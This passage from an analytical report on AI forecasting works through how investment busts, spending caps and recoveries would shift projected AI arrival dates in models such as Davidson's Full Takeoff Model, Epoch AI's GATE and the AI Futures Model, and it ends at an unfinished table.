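It is often unclear whether a "bust" means a lower level of spending or slower growth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, warns that companies may sharply reduce their investment in scaling if it fails to generate revenue. The fivefold annual growth in training compute (0.70 OOM a year) would then "slow substantially", and progress would depend more on algorithms. The sharp reduction sounds like a level shock, but slower growth is a growth shock.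 For a threshold four OOM away, a tenfold cut in spending and a permanent halving of spending growth each delay arrival by one year. At twelve OOM, the cut still delays arrival by one year, but the slower growth delays it by three.

### A lower, earlier or higher cap

Let the spending cap lie *b* OOM above today's spending. Once spending has reached the cap, it can contribute no more than *b* OOM in total, and hardware and algorithms have to supply the rest. Ignoring growth in the cap itself, arrival takes

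*(G − b) / (h + a)* years.

If spending is capped at ten times today's level (*b* = 1), it reaches the cap after two and a half years, when effective compute has grown by 2.5 OOM. For a threshold four OOM away, the remaining 1.5 OOM then accumulate at 0.6 a year and take another two and a half years, so arrival takes five years instead of four. For a threshold twelve OOM away, arrival takes 18.3 years instead of 12, a delay of 6.3 years. Tripling the distance increases the delay more than sixfold because the cap doesn't affect the first 2.5 OOM, which make up most of the shorter distance but only about a fifth of the longer one. The cap causes no delay if the threshold is less than 2.5 OOM away.

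An earlier cap delays AI in the same way as a lower one. If spending levels off a year sooner, it contributes 0.4 OOM less, and hardware and algorithms need 0.4/0.6 years, or about eight months, to make up the difference. A government programme that raised the cap tenfold would bring the twelve-OOM threshold forward by 1/0.6, or 1.7 years. It would bring the four-OOM threshold forward by only one year, because spending would no longer reach the cap before AI arrived. The same calculation, 1/0.49, explains why each tenfold reduction in the Direct Approach's ceiling added two years.

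A recession only slightly lowers a cap tied to national output. If output were permanently 5% lower, the cap would fall by 0.02 OOM, delaying the forecast arrival date by about two weeks. To cause a noticeable delay, a recession would have to reduce the share of their money that investors are willing to put into AI.

The formula for a cap doesn't include the growth rate of spending, *s*, so if spending will reach the cap before AI arrives, how quickly it gets there doesn't affect the arrival date. With the threshold twelve OOM away and the cap at ten times today's spending, a two-year freeze makes spending level off in year 4.5 instead of year 2.5, but AI still arrives after 18.3 years. A tenfold cut doesn't delay arrival either, provided that spending can climb back to the same cap. The delays of 0.8 years for a freeze and one year for a cut therefore apply only if spending is still growing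 when AI arrives.

### Busts followed by catch-up

Spending can also fall and later return to its old path. In the simple model, this does not change the arrival date if spending recovers fully before AI would have arrived. If developers make up only a fraction *c* of the OOM they lost, the delay is (1 − *c*) times what it would have been without a recovery. For example, a two-year freeze delays arrival by 0.4 years if developers make up half of the lost OOM.

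Recoveries take time, so the date also depends on where the threshold lies. Suppose spending stays flat for two years and then grows at twice its usual rate for two more, returning to its old path at the end of year 4. Developers reach a threshold four OOM away on time, but they reach one three OOM away after 3.3 years instead of three. If the fast growth comes first and the flat period second, they reach the nearer threshold after only 2.3 years. A boom that later collapses can still make AI arrive earlier if developers cross the threshold before spending falls back to its old path.

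*Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 post from AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, sets out two simple models of what follows a pause in larger training runs. In one, capabilities catch up with the path they would have followed without the pause. In the other, they resume growing at the old rate and stay behind that path by the full length of the pause. The post places the truth somewhere between the two but doesn't estimate where. One reason to doubt full catch-up is that developers learn from each step, so a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the developer had done a 10²⁷ FLOP run a year earlier. A developer that pauses also loses revenue, new data and staff.

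Historical examples give little support for full catch-up after a pause. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* examines several hundred graphs of technical progress for a trend that recovered after an outside interruption because the technology's inputs had kept improving. The closest match was the land speed record, where progress stopped in 1939, when industry turned to the war, and resumed in earnest in 1963, after jet engines had become available to private buyers. Very fast gains followed for two years but ended just short of the old trend line. The paper concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban.

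This evidence is more relevant to regulatory pauses than to funding busts. Several of the explanations apply specifically to bans, such as that governments tend to extend temporary rules or replace them with other restrictions. After a funding bust there may be nothing to repeal, and according to the post, venture capital might return quickly while skilled people take longer. A forecaster could reasonably assume a fuller recovery from a bad year in the markets than from a ban, but probably not a complete one.

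### Distance, timing and size

The table gives the change in the arrival date, in years, if each event happens on its own. Positive numbers are delays.

| Event | Change in arrival date | Gap of 4 OOM (4 years) | Gap of 12 OOM (12 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending growth halves for good | *G/(R − s/2) − G/R* | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Algorithmic growth halves for good | *G/(R − a/2) − G/R* | 1.2 | 3.5 |
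| Hardware growth halves for good | *G/(R − h/2) − G/R* | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Spending stays flat for two years | *2s/R* | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Spending falls tenfold once | *1/R* | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Spending jumps tenfold once | *−1/R* | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Cap at ten times today's spending | *(G − 1)/(h + a) − G/R* | 1.0 | 6.3 |
| Bust with full catch-up before arrival | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two forecasters can therefore agree on every growth rate and on the size of a slump, but disagree about how long it delays AI. If one thinks AI is four years away and the other twelve, a permanent slowdown delays AI three times as long in the second forecast. They will agree about the effect of a two-year freeze or a tenfold cut, provided that spending isn't near a cap. In both forecasts, a slump that begins in year 5 doesn't affect when developers cross the four-OOM threshold, because they have already crossed it by then.

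In these formulas, losing 0.1 OOM a year has the same effect whether the loss comes from spending, hardware or algorithms. Halving algorithmic growth has a larger effect than halving spending growth only because the example assumes 0.45 OOM a year from algorithms and 0.40 from spending. Hardware contributes 0.15, so even halting hardware progress entirely would have a smaller effect than halving spending growth. Which input matters most in practice depends on how much each growth rate could plausibly change.

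A large one-off fall is mostly a risk for spending, rather than for hardware price-performance or algorithmic progress. A company can cut its training budget by 90% in one board meeting, but its researchers still know the same algorithms and its existing chips still run at the same speed. Hardware price-performance can still worsen, for example if a shortage pushes up chip prices, and an algorithmic breakthrough could have the same effect as a sudden jump in spending.

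### When the inputs move together

All of these results assume that spending, hardware and algorithms change independently. The Direct Approach does too, because Epoch AI samples the growth of each one separately. Futures with slow spending growth are therefore no more likely than others to have slow progress in hardware or algorithms.

Spending on AI probably affects hardware. AI Impacts' post on other technologies points out that AI is one of the major markets for GPUs, the processors on which most developers train their models, and the only market for TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips. Restrictions on AI would therefore probably slow improvements in both, and a long slump in AI investment could do the same. If halving spending growth also halved hardware growth, the delay in reaching the four-OOM threshold would be 1.5 years instead of 1.0.

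The link to algorithms could matter more, because algorithmic growth is three times as large as hardware growth in the example and researchers need compute for their experiments. Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiment compute is the main limit on algorithmic progress. If they are right, these calculations use too high a figure for growth during a spending freeze, 0.6 OOM a year, and a long freeze would delay AI's arrival by more than the formula gives.

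## Models in which investment responds to AI progress

When AI starts to earn money, developers can spend it on more chips, and investors who see the earnings may offer more capital. The calculations so far leave out this feedback because they treat spending as exogenous. AI progress partly determines spending in Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and entirely determines it in Epoch AI's GATE. A slump is harder to simulate in such models because their equations tend to raise spending again after a drop.

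### What happens when investors wake up

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model's technical documentation, describes a feedback loop between production and automation. The economy uses capital, labour and effective compute to produce goods and services, hardware research and software research. The results determine how much capital and compute the economy has in the next time step, and how many tasks AI can do. As AI takes over more tasks, production of all three grows, and some of the extra output buys more compute.

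At first, this loop raises budgets only moderately. Davidson estimates that automating 20% of tasks would multiply world GDP by 1.2 to 2. A developer who spends a fixed share of GDP on its largest run could then spend 0.1 to 0.3 OOM more. Automating half of all tasks would add 0.3 to 0.9 OOM. The model probably places even these gains too early, because it assumes that companies deploy AI as soon as it exists.

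Most of the rise in spending comes from a change in human behaviour that Davidson builds in as an assumption. He thought that AI short of AGI could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world GDP, yet investment in AI was only in the tens of billions when he wrote. He expected investors to "wake up" to this gap at some point. In the model, this happens when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. The new money could come from AI companies reinvesting their revenue or from outsiders impressed by a demonstration. Davidson doesn't model either source in detail and sets only the overall pace of spending growth.

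He splits the budget for the largest training run into two parts, world spending on AI compute and the share of that compute that goes to the largest run. After the wake-up, world spending doubles every three years (0.10 OOM a year). Davidson bases this on recent semiconductor revenues, the time it takes to build a chip factory and the growth of munitions production in wartime. The share rises much faster, though he gives two inconsistent figures for it, a threefold increase each year and a growth rate of 72%. His growth rates compound continuously, so 72% a year is a doubling. His worked example also needs about three years to raise the share tenfold, which again implies a doubling. (The whole budget grows about 2.6-fold a year, which may be what he meant by threefold.)

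A few years after the wake-up, the largest run uses around 10% of the world's AI compute, and from then on its budget grows only as fast as world spending on compute. The budget is also capped at about 1% of world output, but in the simulations AGI typically arrives before spending reaches that cap.

Research spending changes less abruptly. Labour and capital in hardware research grow by about 4% a year before the wake-up and 17% afterwards, up to a ceiling of 1% of world output. Labour in software research grows by 20% a year before and 25% afterwards. Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research produces 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. At that rate, the wake-up raises annual efficiency growth only from about 25% to 31%. The wake-up also leads developers to put up to 20% of the world's compute into running AIs that do software research, which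 matters more as those AIs improve.

The return on hardware research looks far higher, at five doublings of price-performance for each doubling of cumulative spending. But cumulative spending responds slowly to a rise in annual spending because it includes everything companies spent in earlier years. If annual spending growth rises from 5% to 17%, cumulative spending is growing by only 7% a year after three years, and its growth rate takes nearly eight years to reach 10%. A research boom that begins three years before AGI would therefore raise the compute a dollar buys by only about 15%.

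### An earlier, later or weaker wake-up

Davidson attributes about two years of the difference between his dates and those of Bio Anchors to faster growth in training budgets, and about six to AI that speeds up research and the economy before AGI arrives. The two years cover his whole spending path, not just the timing of the wake-up. The median AGI date differs by as much between two write-ups of the same model, at 2045 in the technical documentation and 2043 in Davidson's report.

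A hand calculation can isolate the effect of the wake-up. Suppose effective compute grows by 0.3 OOM a year before the wake-up. Afterwards, it follows Davidson's simple version without AI automation, growing by 0.7 OOM a year until the largest run's share of the world's compute has risen tenfold, and by 0.4 OOM a year after that. The table shows how many years each change adds to the arrival date, for thresholds two and five OOM above the point where AI can automate 6% of tasks.

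| Change | Two OOM away (2.9 years) | Five OOM away (10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Wake-up two years early | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Wake-up two years late | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Largest run's share rises half as fast | 0.8 | 0 |
| Share can rise only threefold | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| World compute spending doubles every six years | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| No wake-up at all | 3.8 | 6.7 |

For the distant threshold, how quickly the share rises does not affect when AGI arrives, because the share reaches its cap well before then either way. The arrival date depends on the level of the cap and how fast world spending grows afterwards. For the near threshold, developers are still raising the share when AGI arrives, so hesitation delays AGI more. In both cases, a wake-up that comes two years late delays AGI by much less than two years.

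The full model adds AI automation, which makes growth accelerate. This acceleration depends on effective compute, so if a late wake-up holds back compute, AI also starts speeding up research later. Much of the delay therefore carries through to AGI's arrival date, despite the faster growth.

The assumed pace before the wake-up, 0.3 OOM a year, matters more than anything in the table and is deliberately slow. Davidson estimated in 2023 that the largest run's share could still rise by three to four OOM, and that only one to two OOM of room would remain by 2030. This implies that he expected the share to grow by roughly 0.3 OOM a year until then, about as fast as after the wake-up, although some of that growth might come after an early wake-up. If developers are already raising the share at that pace, moving the wake-up changes the arrival date much less. Effective compute has grown by about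 1.03 OOM a year, faster than the 0.7 that Davidson's simple version assumes for the years just after investors wake up.

A user can weaken the wake-up by lowering the growth rates or raising the 6% trigger, but reversing it is harder. The trigger depends on what AI can do, and AI doesn't lose abilities in a recession, so the condition stays satisfied once AI has met it. A slump before the wake-up can only postpone it, because hardware and algorithms keep improving until AI can do 6% of tasks.

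Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with varying inputs, in which fast spending growth in one area of AI usually goes with fast growth in the others. These correlated inputs represent a general boom or slump better than those of the Direct Approach, which draws its growth rates independently. Davidson suspects that he made the correlations too strong, which would exaggerate the extreme outcomes.

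### A planner who chooses how much to invest

Davidson lists his model's omission of investors' incentives as a limitation, and calls his assumptions about the wake-up "hacky". In GATE, a social planner instead chooses investment to pursue a goal, and can spend each year's output on consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as factories.

The planner makes these choices so as to maximise

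*∫ e^(−(β − g)t) × (c(t)^(1 − η) − 1)/(1 − η) dt,*

where *c* is consumption per person, *g* is population growth and *β* is the discount rate, 5% a year by default. The number *η*, 1.45 by default, determines how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If people will consume ten times as much in the future, an extra dollar then is worth only about 3.5% of an extra dollar now, even before discounting. This gives the planner a reason to let people consume more today. Against it stands the prospect of automating most work, which would raise output so much that the planner still invests heavily.

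GATE's planner has perfect foresight, so when it buys chips in the first year, it already accounts for what AI will earn decades later. It can start building long before AI earns much, whereas the investors in Davidson's model wait until AI can do 6% of tasks. The program that solves GATE starts with a guess at the whole plan and adjusts it until the total value stops rising. It plans over 160 years and reports the first 80.

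### Why a fast build-out is expensive

GATE limits this eagerness with adjustment costs, which represent the bottlenecks in making and installing chips. Let *x* be the chips added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock. The total cost, relative to buying the same chips at list price, is

*((1 + ax)^χ − 1) / (χax).*

Here *a* is the time over which the industry can expand without great difficulty, two years by default, and *χ* sets how steeply costs rise, four by default. With these values, the formula gives the following costs:

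| Chips added in a year, as a share of the stock | Cost relative to list price |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times |
| 30% | 2.3 times |
| 50% | 3.8 times |
| 100% | 10 times |
| 200% | 39 times |

Adding 30% only keeps the stock constant, since 30% of the chips wear out or become obsolete each year. Some evidence supports the two-year figure. In a study of 635 chip factories, building one took 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region. Epoch AI set the exponent by judgement. It used two for ordinary capital and chose a range of three to five for chips, assuming that they must be harder to scale up.

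These costs also weaken the effect of a spending cut. If the world is adding 100% to its stock of chips each year and then halves the budget, it still adds 77%, because the purchases it gives up are the most expensive ones. After a tenfold cut it adds 37%, enough for the stock to keep growing slowly. A tenfold increase in the budget only slightly more than doubles the number of new chips. In the simpler models, a tenfold change in spending always changes compute tenfold.

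The result depends on the exponent. With an exponent of three, a tenfold cut in spending leaves additions of only 27%, and the stock shrinks. The result also applies only when spending changes worldwide. If one developer cuts its budget while everyone else keeps buying, chips stay expensive and that developer's compute falls roughly in proportion to the cut.

An uneven build-out costs more than a steady one. With a constant stock, adding 100% one year and nothing the next costs 2.7 times as much as adding 50% in both years. A planner with foresight would avoid this, but real investors may not.

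Research spending has an even weaker effect in GATE. The growth rate of hardware or software efficiency, *E*, is

*θ × E^(−φ) × I^λ,*

where *I* is annual spending on that kind of research, *θ* is a constant and *φ* makes progress harder as efficiency rises. The default for *λ* is 0.14. (A table in the paper gives 0.0625 for software, apparently because the default and the bottom of the range have changed places.) With *λ* at 0.14, a tenfold cut in research spending slows the growth of efficiency by only 28%.

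### Switches that stand in for shocks

A user who wants less investment can choose from several settings. The most relevant is investor uncertainty. With this switch on, the planner no longer knows how many tasks AI will eventually automate and considers several candidate curves relating compute to automation. All of them follow the true curve up to a point. One continues to full automation, and the others level off at, say, 30% or 60% of tasks. If *G(fᵢ)* is the probability that the planner gives to curve *fᵢ*, and *U* is the value of a plan if that curve is correct, the planner maximises

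*Σ G(fᵢ) × U(plan, fᵢ).*

When AI passes the point where a candidate path levels off, the planner discards that path and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. For example, a planner might start with a 50% chance of full automation, a 25% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks, and a 25% chance that it stops at 60%. Once AI automates more than 30% of tasks, the probability of full automation rises to 0.50/0.75, or 67%, and once it automates more than 60%, the probability rises to 100%.

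Epoch expects this uncertainty to reduce or delay investment, partly because the planner is averse to risk. The planner invests cautiously at first, but because the true curve always reaches full automation, each discovery makes it more confident. The switch can represent hesitant investors, but not investors who expected too much and pull out after a disappointment, which is how many people imagine an AI bust.

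The research wedge represents a different problem. When one company's research also benefits its competitors, the company receives only part of the return and invests less than would be best for society. GATE imitates this with a number *ξ* greater than one, by which the planner divides research spending when judging its effect. The paper gives the perceived return on an extra dollar as

*θ × λ × E^(−φ) × (I/ξ)^(λ − 1).*

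As written, this equation makes research look more attractive, because *λ − 1* is negative and a smaller *I/ξ* therefore gives a larger result. Differentiating the growth equation gives an extra factor of 1/*ξ* that this equation seems to omit. Restoring it means that a wedge of two lowers the perceived return by only 9%. According to an appendix, however, the planner underestimates returns by the whole factor *ξ*, which would be 50%. In that case, if nothing else changed, the planner would cut research spending by more than half and efficiency would grow about 11% more slowly. Anyone using the wedge would need to check which version the code contains.

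Under either version, research turns out better than the planner expects year after year, but the planner never learns from this or changes its plan. The program first solves the model with the mistaken returns, then calculates what would happen if the planner followed that plan under the actual returns. The wedge is therefore suitable for modeling permanent underinvestment but not a temporary slump.

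The closest way to represent more expensive capital is to raise the discount rate. Ignoring population growth, a benefit 20 years away counts for 37% of its value at a 5% rate and 25% at 7%, the top of Epoch's range. The higher rate applies in every year, so it represents a permanently impatient society better than it represents a few years of tight credit.

Users can also cap training runs or tax hardware to represent policy. If the planner kept the same budget, a 100% tax on chips would halve the amount spent on the chips themselves, which reduces additions from 100% to 77% in the example above. The planner might also move money from chips into research or ordinary capital.

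A cap on training can have a more lasting effect. In GATE, running a model for longer partly substitutes for training it more, but with the default settings this adds at most the equivalent of 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute. AI can't do tasks that would need a larger boost, however much compute is available to run it. If the user permanently caps the effective compute of training runs, full automation may therefore never arrive. The spending ceilings in Bio Anchors and the Direct Approach only delay arrival, because hardware and algorithms continue to improve while spending is capped.

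GATE's simplest settings are bundles of preset values at the 5th percentile, median and 95th percentile. They are a poor way to study spending because they change many inputs at once, and the percentiles don't necessarily cover the range of informed opinion. In *Comments from Ryan*, a review for Epoch AI, Greenblatt reported that the 95th-percentile preset was much less aggressive than his own median forecast. He thought GATE was better than earlier models at showing how revenue from automation pays for more chip factories. His main criticism was that it effectively leaves out AI that is faster or better than humans.

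The paper mainly describes whether the add-ons lower or delay investment, rather than how many years of delay they cause. In the interactive version, users can easily find that number for a particular set of inputs by saving one run with an add-on and one without it, then comparing them. How meaningful the number is depends on the run without the add-on.

### A baseline that spends a fifth of world output

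GATE's baseline contains an investment boom much larger than anything in the exogenous models. When Epoch AI announced *GATE*, it wrote that investment in compute may exceed 10% of world GDP, about fifty times the level at the time. The model's planner diverts much of this money from ordinary capital and spends it before AI produces much of value. With the default settings, the planner immediately devotes 20% of world output to AI development, or nearly $20 trillion a year. Epoch calls this unrealistic and attributes such results to limitations of the model, such as the assumption that AI without a body can replace people at every task, when in practice it would often need robots or other equipment.

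A slowdown is difficult to interpret in GATE because baseline spending grows so much. By default, the model starts with actual compute investment of $200 billion a year, about 0.2% of world output. A scenario that halves AI spending relative to the baseline would still leave roughly $10 trillion a year, fifty times the starting amount and the largest investment boom in history.

At very high levels of spending, most of an extra dollar goes to adjustment costs, so halving the money for chips reduces the number of new chips by less than a quarter. An analyst could be wrongly reassured that arrival dates hardly depend on investment, when the effect is small because the baseline starts at a level where more money buys little. In the Direct Approach, a very low spending ceiling can lead to the same mistake.

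A better procedure is to make the baseline resemble actual spending before adding a shock. The *GATE* paper suggests that one way to explore the model is to calibrate it to current compute spending. The initial share of automated tasks is already chosen to match that spending, but this doesn't stop the planner from investing far more from the first year. A user could keep the planner's investment close to the observed path with a limit, or try a higher discount rate and steeper adjustment costs. The limit is more transparent, although it makes investment partly exogenous.

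### Imposing a bust from outside

GATE has no financial markets, so it cannot produce a financial crisis, even with a well-calibrated planner. It also has no competing firms. Companies competing for the same market may build more data centres than their combined revenue can support, and some may then fail. A planner acting for everyone has no reason to overbuild in this way. The paper acknowledges that a coordinated planner may give the wrong pace and pattern of AI progress.

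The user therefore has to impose the bust. If the spending limit is in the model from the start, the planner foresees it and can buy extra chips beforehand, so the result would represent a bust that everyone expected. To simulate a surprise, the user would have to run the model normally up to the year of the crash, then solve it again from there with the limit in place, starting with the stocks of chips, capital and knowledge at that point.

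The chip stock behaves differently here from the frozen budgets in the earlier formulas. Well below the physical limits on computing, the growth rate of effective compute in GATE is

*growth of software efficiency − 30% + x,*

where the 30% is depreciation and *x* is again the chips added as a share of the stock. Epoch's starting value for software growth is 70% a year. If chip purchases stop completely, effective compute still grows by 40% a year (0.17 OOM) as long as software research continues at that pace. With *x* at 100%, it would have grown by 140% a year (0.61 OOM), so a two-year halt leaves effective compute about 0.87 OOM behind.

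If the budget then returns to the path it would have followed without the halt, the same money expands the much smaller stock of chips faster in percentage terms, despite the higher adjustment costs. By a hand calculation with the default settings, the world makes up half of the missing 0.87 OOM in about a year and a half and three quarters of it in a little over three years. This supports the main argument for endogenous models, that a cut in spending can partly undo itself. In the earlier formulas, a developer whose spending resumed only its old growth rate stayed behind permanently.

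In GATE, investment may rebound after a halt. Compute is then scarcer than planned while the tasks it could automate are just as valuable, so the planner has a strong reason to invest again, and the new budget isn't tied to the previous year's depressed level. In the Full Takeoff Model, by contrast, the share of output going to training grows at a set rate. If a user cuts that share, it stays below its old path until it reaches a cap or AI raises GDP enough to compensate.

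How quickly real investors would return depends on what caused the bust. If banks stopped lending for reasons unrelated to AI, the technology would still be profitable and investment could recover as soon as credit did, much as in GATE. If AI products had earned less than investors expected, the case for recovery would be weaker, because recovery depends on those same earnings. GATE treats both cases the same way, because full automation always pays off eventually in the model. If disappointing earnings caused the bust, a forecaster would do better to set the spending path by hand for several years than to let the model's planner restore spending.

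## When a spending cut also slows algorithmic progress

In the formulas for booms and busts, algorithms improve at the same pace regardless of the budget. But researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments. They train one model with a proposed change to how it learns and one without, and the company adopts the change if it helps. These trial runs need the same kind of chips as the final training run, and together they can use many more of them. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assume that final training takes only a tenth of a developer's research compute.

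A developer that uses most of its research compute for experiments could hide the effects of a cut for a while. Suppose its research compute falls from 100 units to 50 and it keeps the final run at 10. Experiments then fall from 90 units to 40. The next model is as large as planned, but the developer has fewer improvements to put into later models. An analyst who watches only the size of the largest run would miss the effect of the cut at first.

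### Why slower compute growth may count twice

Whitfill and colleagues derive a simple rule for this effect, that halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons. They start with two equations. In the first, an AI's time horizon *Y* depends on its effective compute:

*Y = F(A × C),*

where *C* is training compute, *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *F* can be any smooth function for now. The second is a standard economic model of how people produce ideas:

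*dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × X^λ.*

Here *X* is experiment compute, *λ* sets how strongly extra experiments speed up research, and *β* sets how much harder improvements become to find as algorithms get better. Whitfill and colleagues leave out researchers' labour because they treat compute as the main bottleneck, partly to keep the mathematics simple.

Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that algorithms grow at a rate proportional to *X^λ / A^β*. If experiment compute grows steadily, this rate settles down. When algorithms improve too fast, the denominator outgrows the numerator and progress slows, and when they improve too slowly, the reverse happens. The rate is stable only when *A^β* and *X^λ* grow equally fast, so

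*growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of X.*

Let *γ* be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The first equation then gives

*growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A).*

If training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, *C* and *X* both grow as fast as the total, and the two results combine into

*growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute.*

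Time horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates between 2019 and 2025, which is possible in this model only if *γ* stayed constant too. The coefficient on compute growth is then constant, so time-horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. A compute slowdown affects progress in two ways, because it leaves developers with smaller training runs and fewer experiments.

The historical trends alone can't establish that halving compute growth would halve the growth in time horizons. If algorithms had improved at a constant rate for reasons unrelated to compute, time horizons would have followed the same steady trend, but halving compute growth would then reduce their growth by less than half. The proportional rule holds only if algorithmic progress depends on compute as in the second equation.

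### A test on Llama and Qwen

The theory predicts that for models that share the same algorithms but differ in training compute, a graph of time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should be a straight line. Its slope, *γ*, should be the same for every family of models. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families with models of several sizes trained in nearly the same way. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama, they also used METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does.

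Whitfill and colleagues fitted a single slope to 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The common slope accounts for about 91% of the variation that those starting levels leave unexplained (a shared-slope R² of 0.906). The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same amount of text, which is too little for the largest to make full use of its compute. The researchers therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have achieved the same training result, which raised the R² to 0.949.

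This is decent support for a constant *γ* over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it comes from only two model families, and some levelling off remains. It also doesn't test the more controversial half of the theory, because comparing models with the same algorithms can show what a larger training run achieves but not how many experiments it took to find those algorithms.

The fitted slope is about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long if algorithms stay the same. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* gives a higher figure, 5 times, in its title. Comparing models from different years would tend to give a higher figure, because newer models usually have better algorithms as well as more compute.

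Whitfill and colleagues combine the slope with METR's trend to estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold, so the estimate fits almost any view of how fast algorithms improve. That uncertainty matters in the dispute over whether AI could do research without more compute.

### From OpenAI's projections to delays

Whitfill and colleagues forecast time horizons by dividing past time-horizon growth by past compute growth and multiplying the result by projected compute growth. They use only OpenAI's data because OpenAI has the longest record of both time horizons and compute. They convert its projected spending into FLOP by assuming that price-performance keeps improving as it did from 2018 to 2025. This method produces the delays described earlier of four years for month-long tasks at 50% reliability and seven years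 at 80%.

The projections end in 2030, and from then on compute grows at the rate projected for 2029 to 2030. A single year of one company's plans therefore determines compute growth throughout the 2030s, when the longest delays occur. OpenAI has since revised its plans, and Whitfill and colleagues describe the scenario as mainly illustrative.

The first of two checks on the model's simplifications adds human researchers to the second equation. Estimates for OpenAI give researchers two-thirds of the weight in research and compute one-third. Halving compute growth, with hiring unchanged, then lowers time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small partly because the training run still depends entirely on compute, and partly because OpenAI's staff has grown only 1.6-fold a year. In a slump, a company might also hire fewer people, which would bring the figure back towards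 50%.

The second check has a much larger effect. Whitfill and colleagues let *γ* decline as compute grows, as the levelling off in the test might suggest. This fits the data slightly better, with an R² of 0.972, and the slowdown then delays one-week tasks by seven years instead of two. If each increase in compute adds less to the time horizon, reaching a given task length takes more compute, so developers still have further to go when growth slows. The main forecast is therefore too optimistic if returns are diminishing, but too pessimistic if they are increasing, for example because AI systems find it easier to go from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-hour to two-hour tasks.

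### The earlier example with linked algorithms

In the earlier illustrative example, spending contributes 0.40 OOM a year, hardware 0.15 and algorithms 0.45. Spending and hardware together increase physical compute by 0.55 OOM a year. If algorithmic growth is proportional to compute growth, each OOM of compute brings another 0.45/0.55, or 0.82 OOM, of algorithmic efficiency.

If spending growth halves, compute growth falls from 0.55 to 0.35 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, which reduces algorithmic growth from 0.45 to 0.29. Effective compute then grows by 0.64 OOM a year, compared with 0.80 if algorithmic growth didn't depend on compute growth. A threshold four OOM away takes 6.3 years to reach instead of 4.0, so the delay is 2.3 years, compared with 1.0 if algorithmic growth were unaffected.

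The other shocks change as follows. Each entry is a delay in years.

| Event | 4 OOM, independent | 4 OOM, linked | 12 OOM, independent | 12 OOM, linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending growth halves for good | 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 6.9 |
| Spending stays flat for two years | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Spending falls tenfold once, then grows as before | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Cap at ten times today's spending | 1.0 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 25 |

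Temporary shocks now delay arrival by a little less than twice as much. The cap causes a much longer delay, because once spending levels off, only cheaper hardware adds compute, and effective compute grows by 0.27 OOM a year instead of 0.60. If algorithmic progress does depend on compute, spending caps therefore matter far more to a forecast than the first version of the example suggested.

These figures assume that algorithmic growth adjusts at once. Whitfill and colleagues make the same assumption and estimate that half of the adjustment takes only months, or slightly longer in a slowdown. In the example, halving spending growth delays the nearer threshold by 2.0 years under their second equation with *β* = 1, compared with 2.3 years under the shortcut.

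The shortcut works less well if compute stops growing. It predicts that algorithmic progress would stop immediately, even though researchers could still run as many experiments as the year before. In the second equation, progress continues but gradually slows as ideas become harder to find. With *β* = 1, algorithms would gain 0.49 OOM in the first two years of a compute freeze, compared with 0.90 OOM without the freeze.

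Adjustment is similarly slow in the AI Futures Model. With the parameters of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its developers, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030. If training and experiment compute stop growing at the start of 2027, it arrives in 2039. If growth stops at the start of 2029 instead, it arrives in March 2031, only about a year late.

Experiment compute has been growing about threefold a year and the number of researchers about twofold. In the model, compute accounts for roughly 70% of the growth in research effort. A spending freeze removes that share, but the effect of the missing experiments takes years to build up. Software progress averages about half its normal rate over the first twelve years and only later approaches 30% of it. Training compute also stops growing, so overall progress runs at about a quarter of its normal speed. A freeze that starts shortly before the milestone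 leaves too little time for most of this slowdown to occur.

### Why a sudden cut needs a different equation

The AI Futures Model, the Full Takeoff Model and GATE calculate effective compute by multiplying all the training compute developers have accumulated so far by current algorithmic efficiency. This does little harm while growth is smooth, but it causes problems when a developer suddenly loses most of its chips.

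Dividing the stock by ten to represent a tenfold spending cut exaggerates the damage. It makes effective compute drop by one OOM overnight, as if the developer had to throw away its best model and retrain on a smaller budget. In reality, the developer keeps that model, can train it further and can use it in research.

The modeller could instead keep the existing stock and let it grow at a tenth of the old rate. This method understates the effect of the cut, because software efficiency continues to rise, and multiplying it by the stock applies every new algorithm to all earlier training. A discovery made after the cut would instantly improve computation from years before. In practice, a developer has to spend new FLOP to benefit from a better algorithm, and after the cut it can no longer afford to do that on the old scale.

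In 2026, the AI Futures group modified its model to avoid both errors. It treated effective compute, *E*, as something that builds up from each year's training:

*dE/dt = T × A,*

where *T* is the training compute a developer uses per year. Better algorithms now raise the value of new training only. A cut reduces *T*, and nothing happens to the *E* already in hand.

In this illustrative example, the developer's compute falls tenfold today and stays at that level. Algorithms continue to improve by 0.45 OOM a year, so the methods differ only in their accounting. The table shows how far their results differ, measured as the change in effective compute from today's level, in OOM.

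| Method | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
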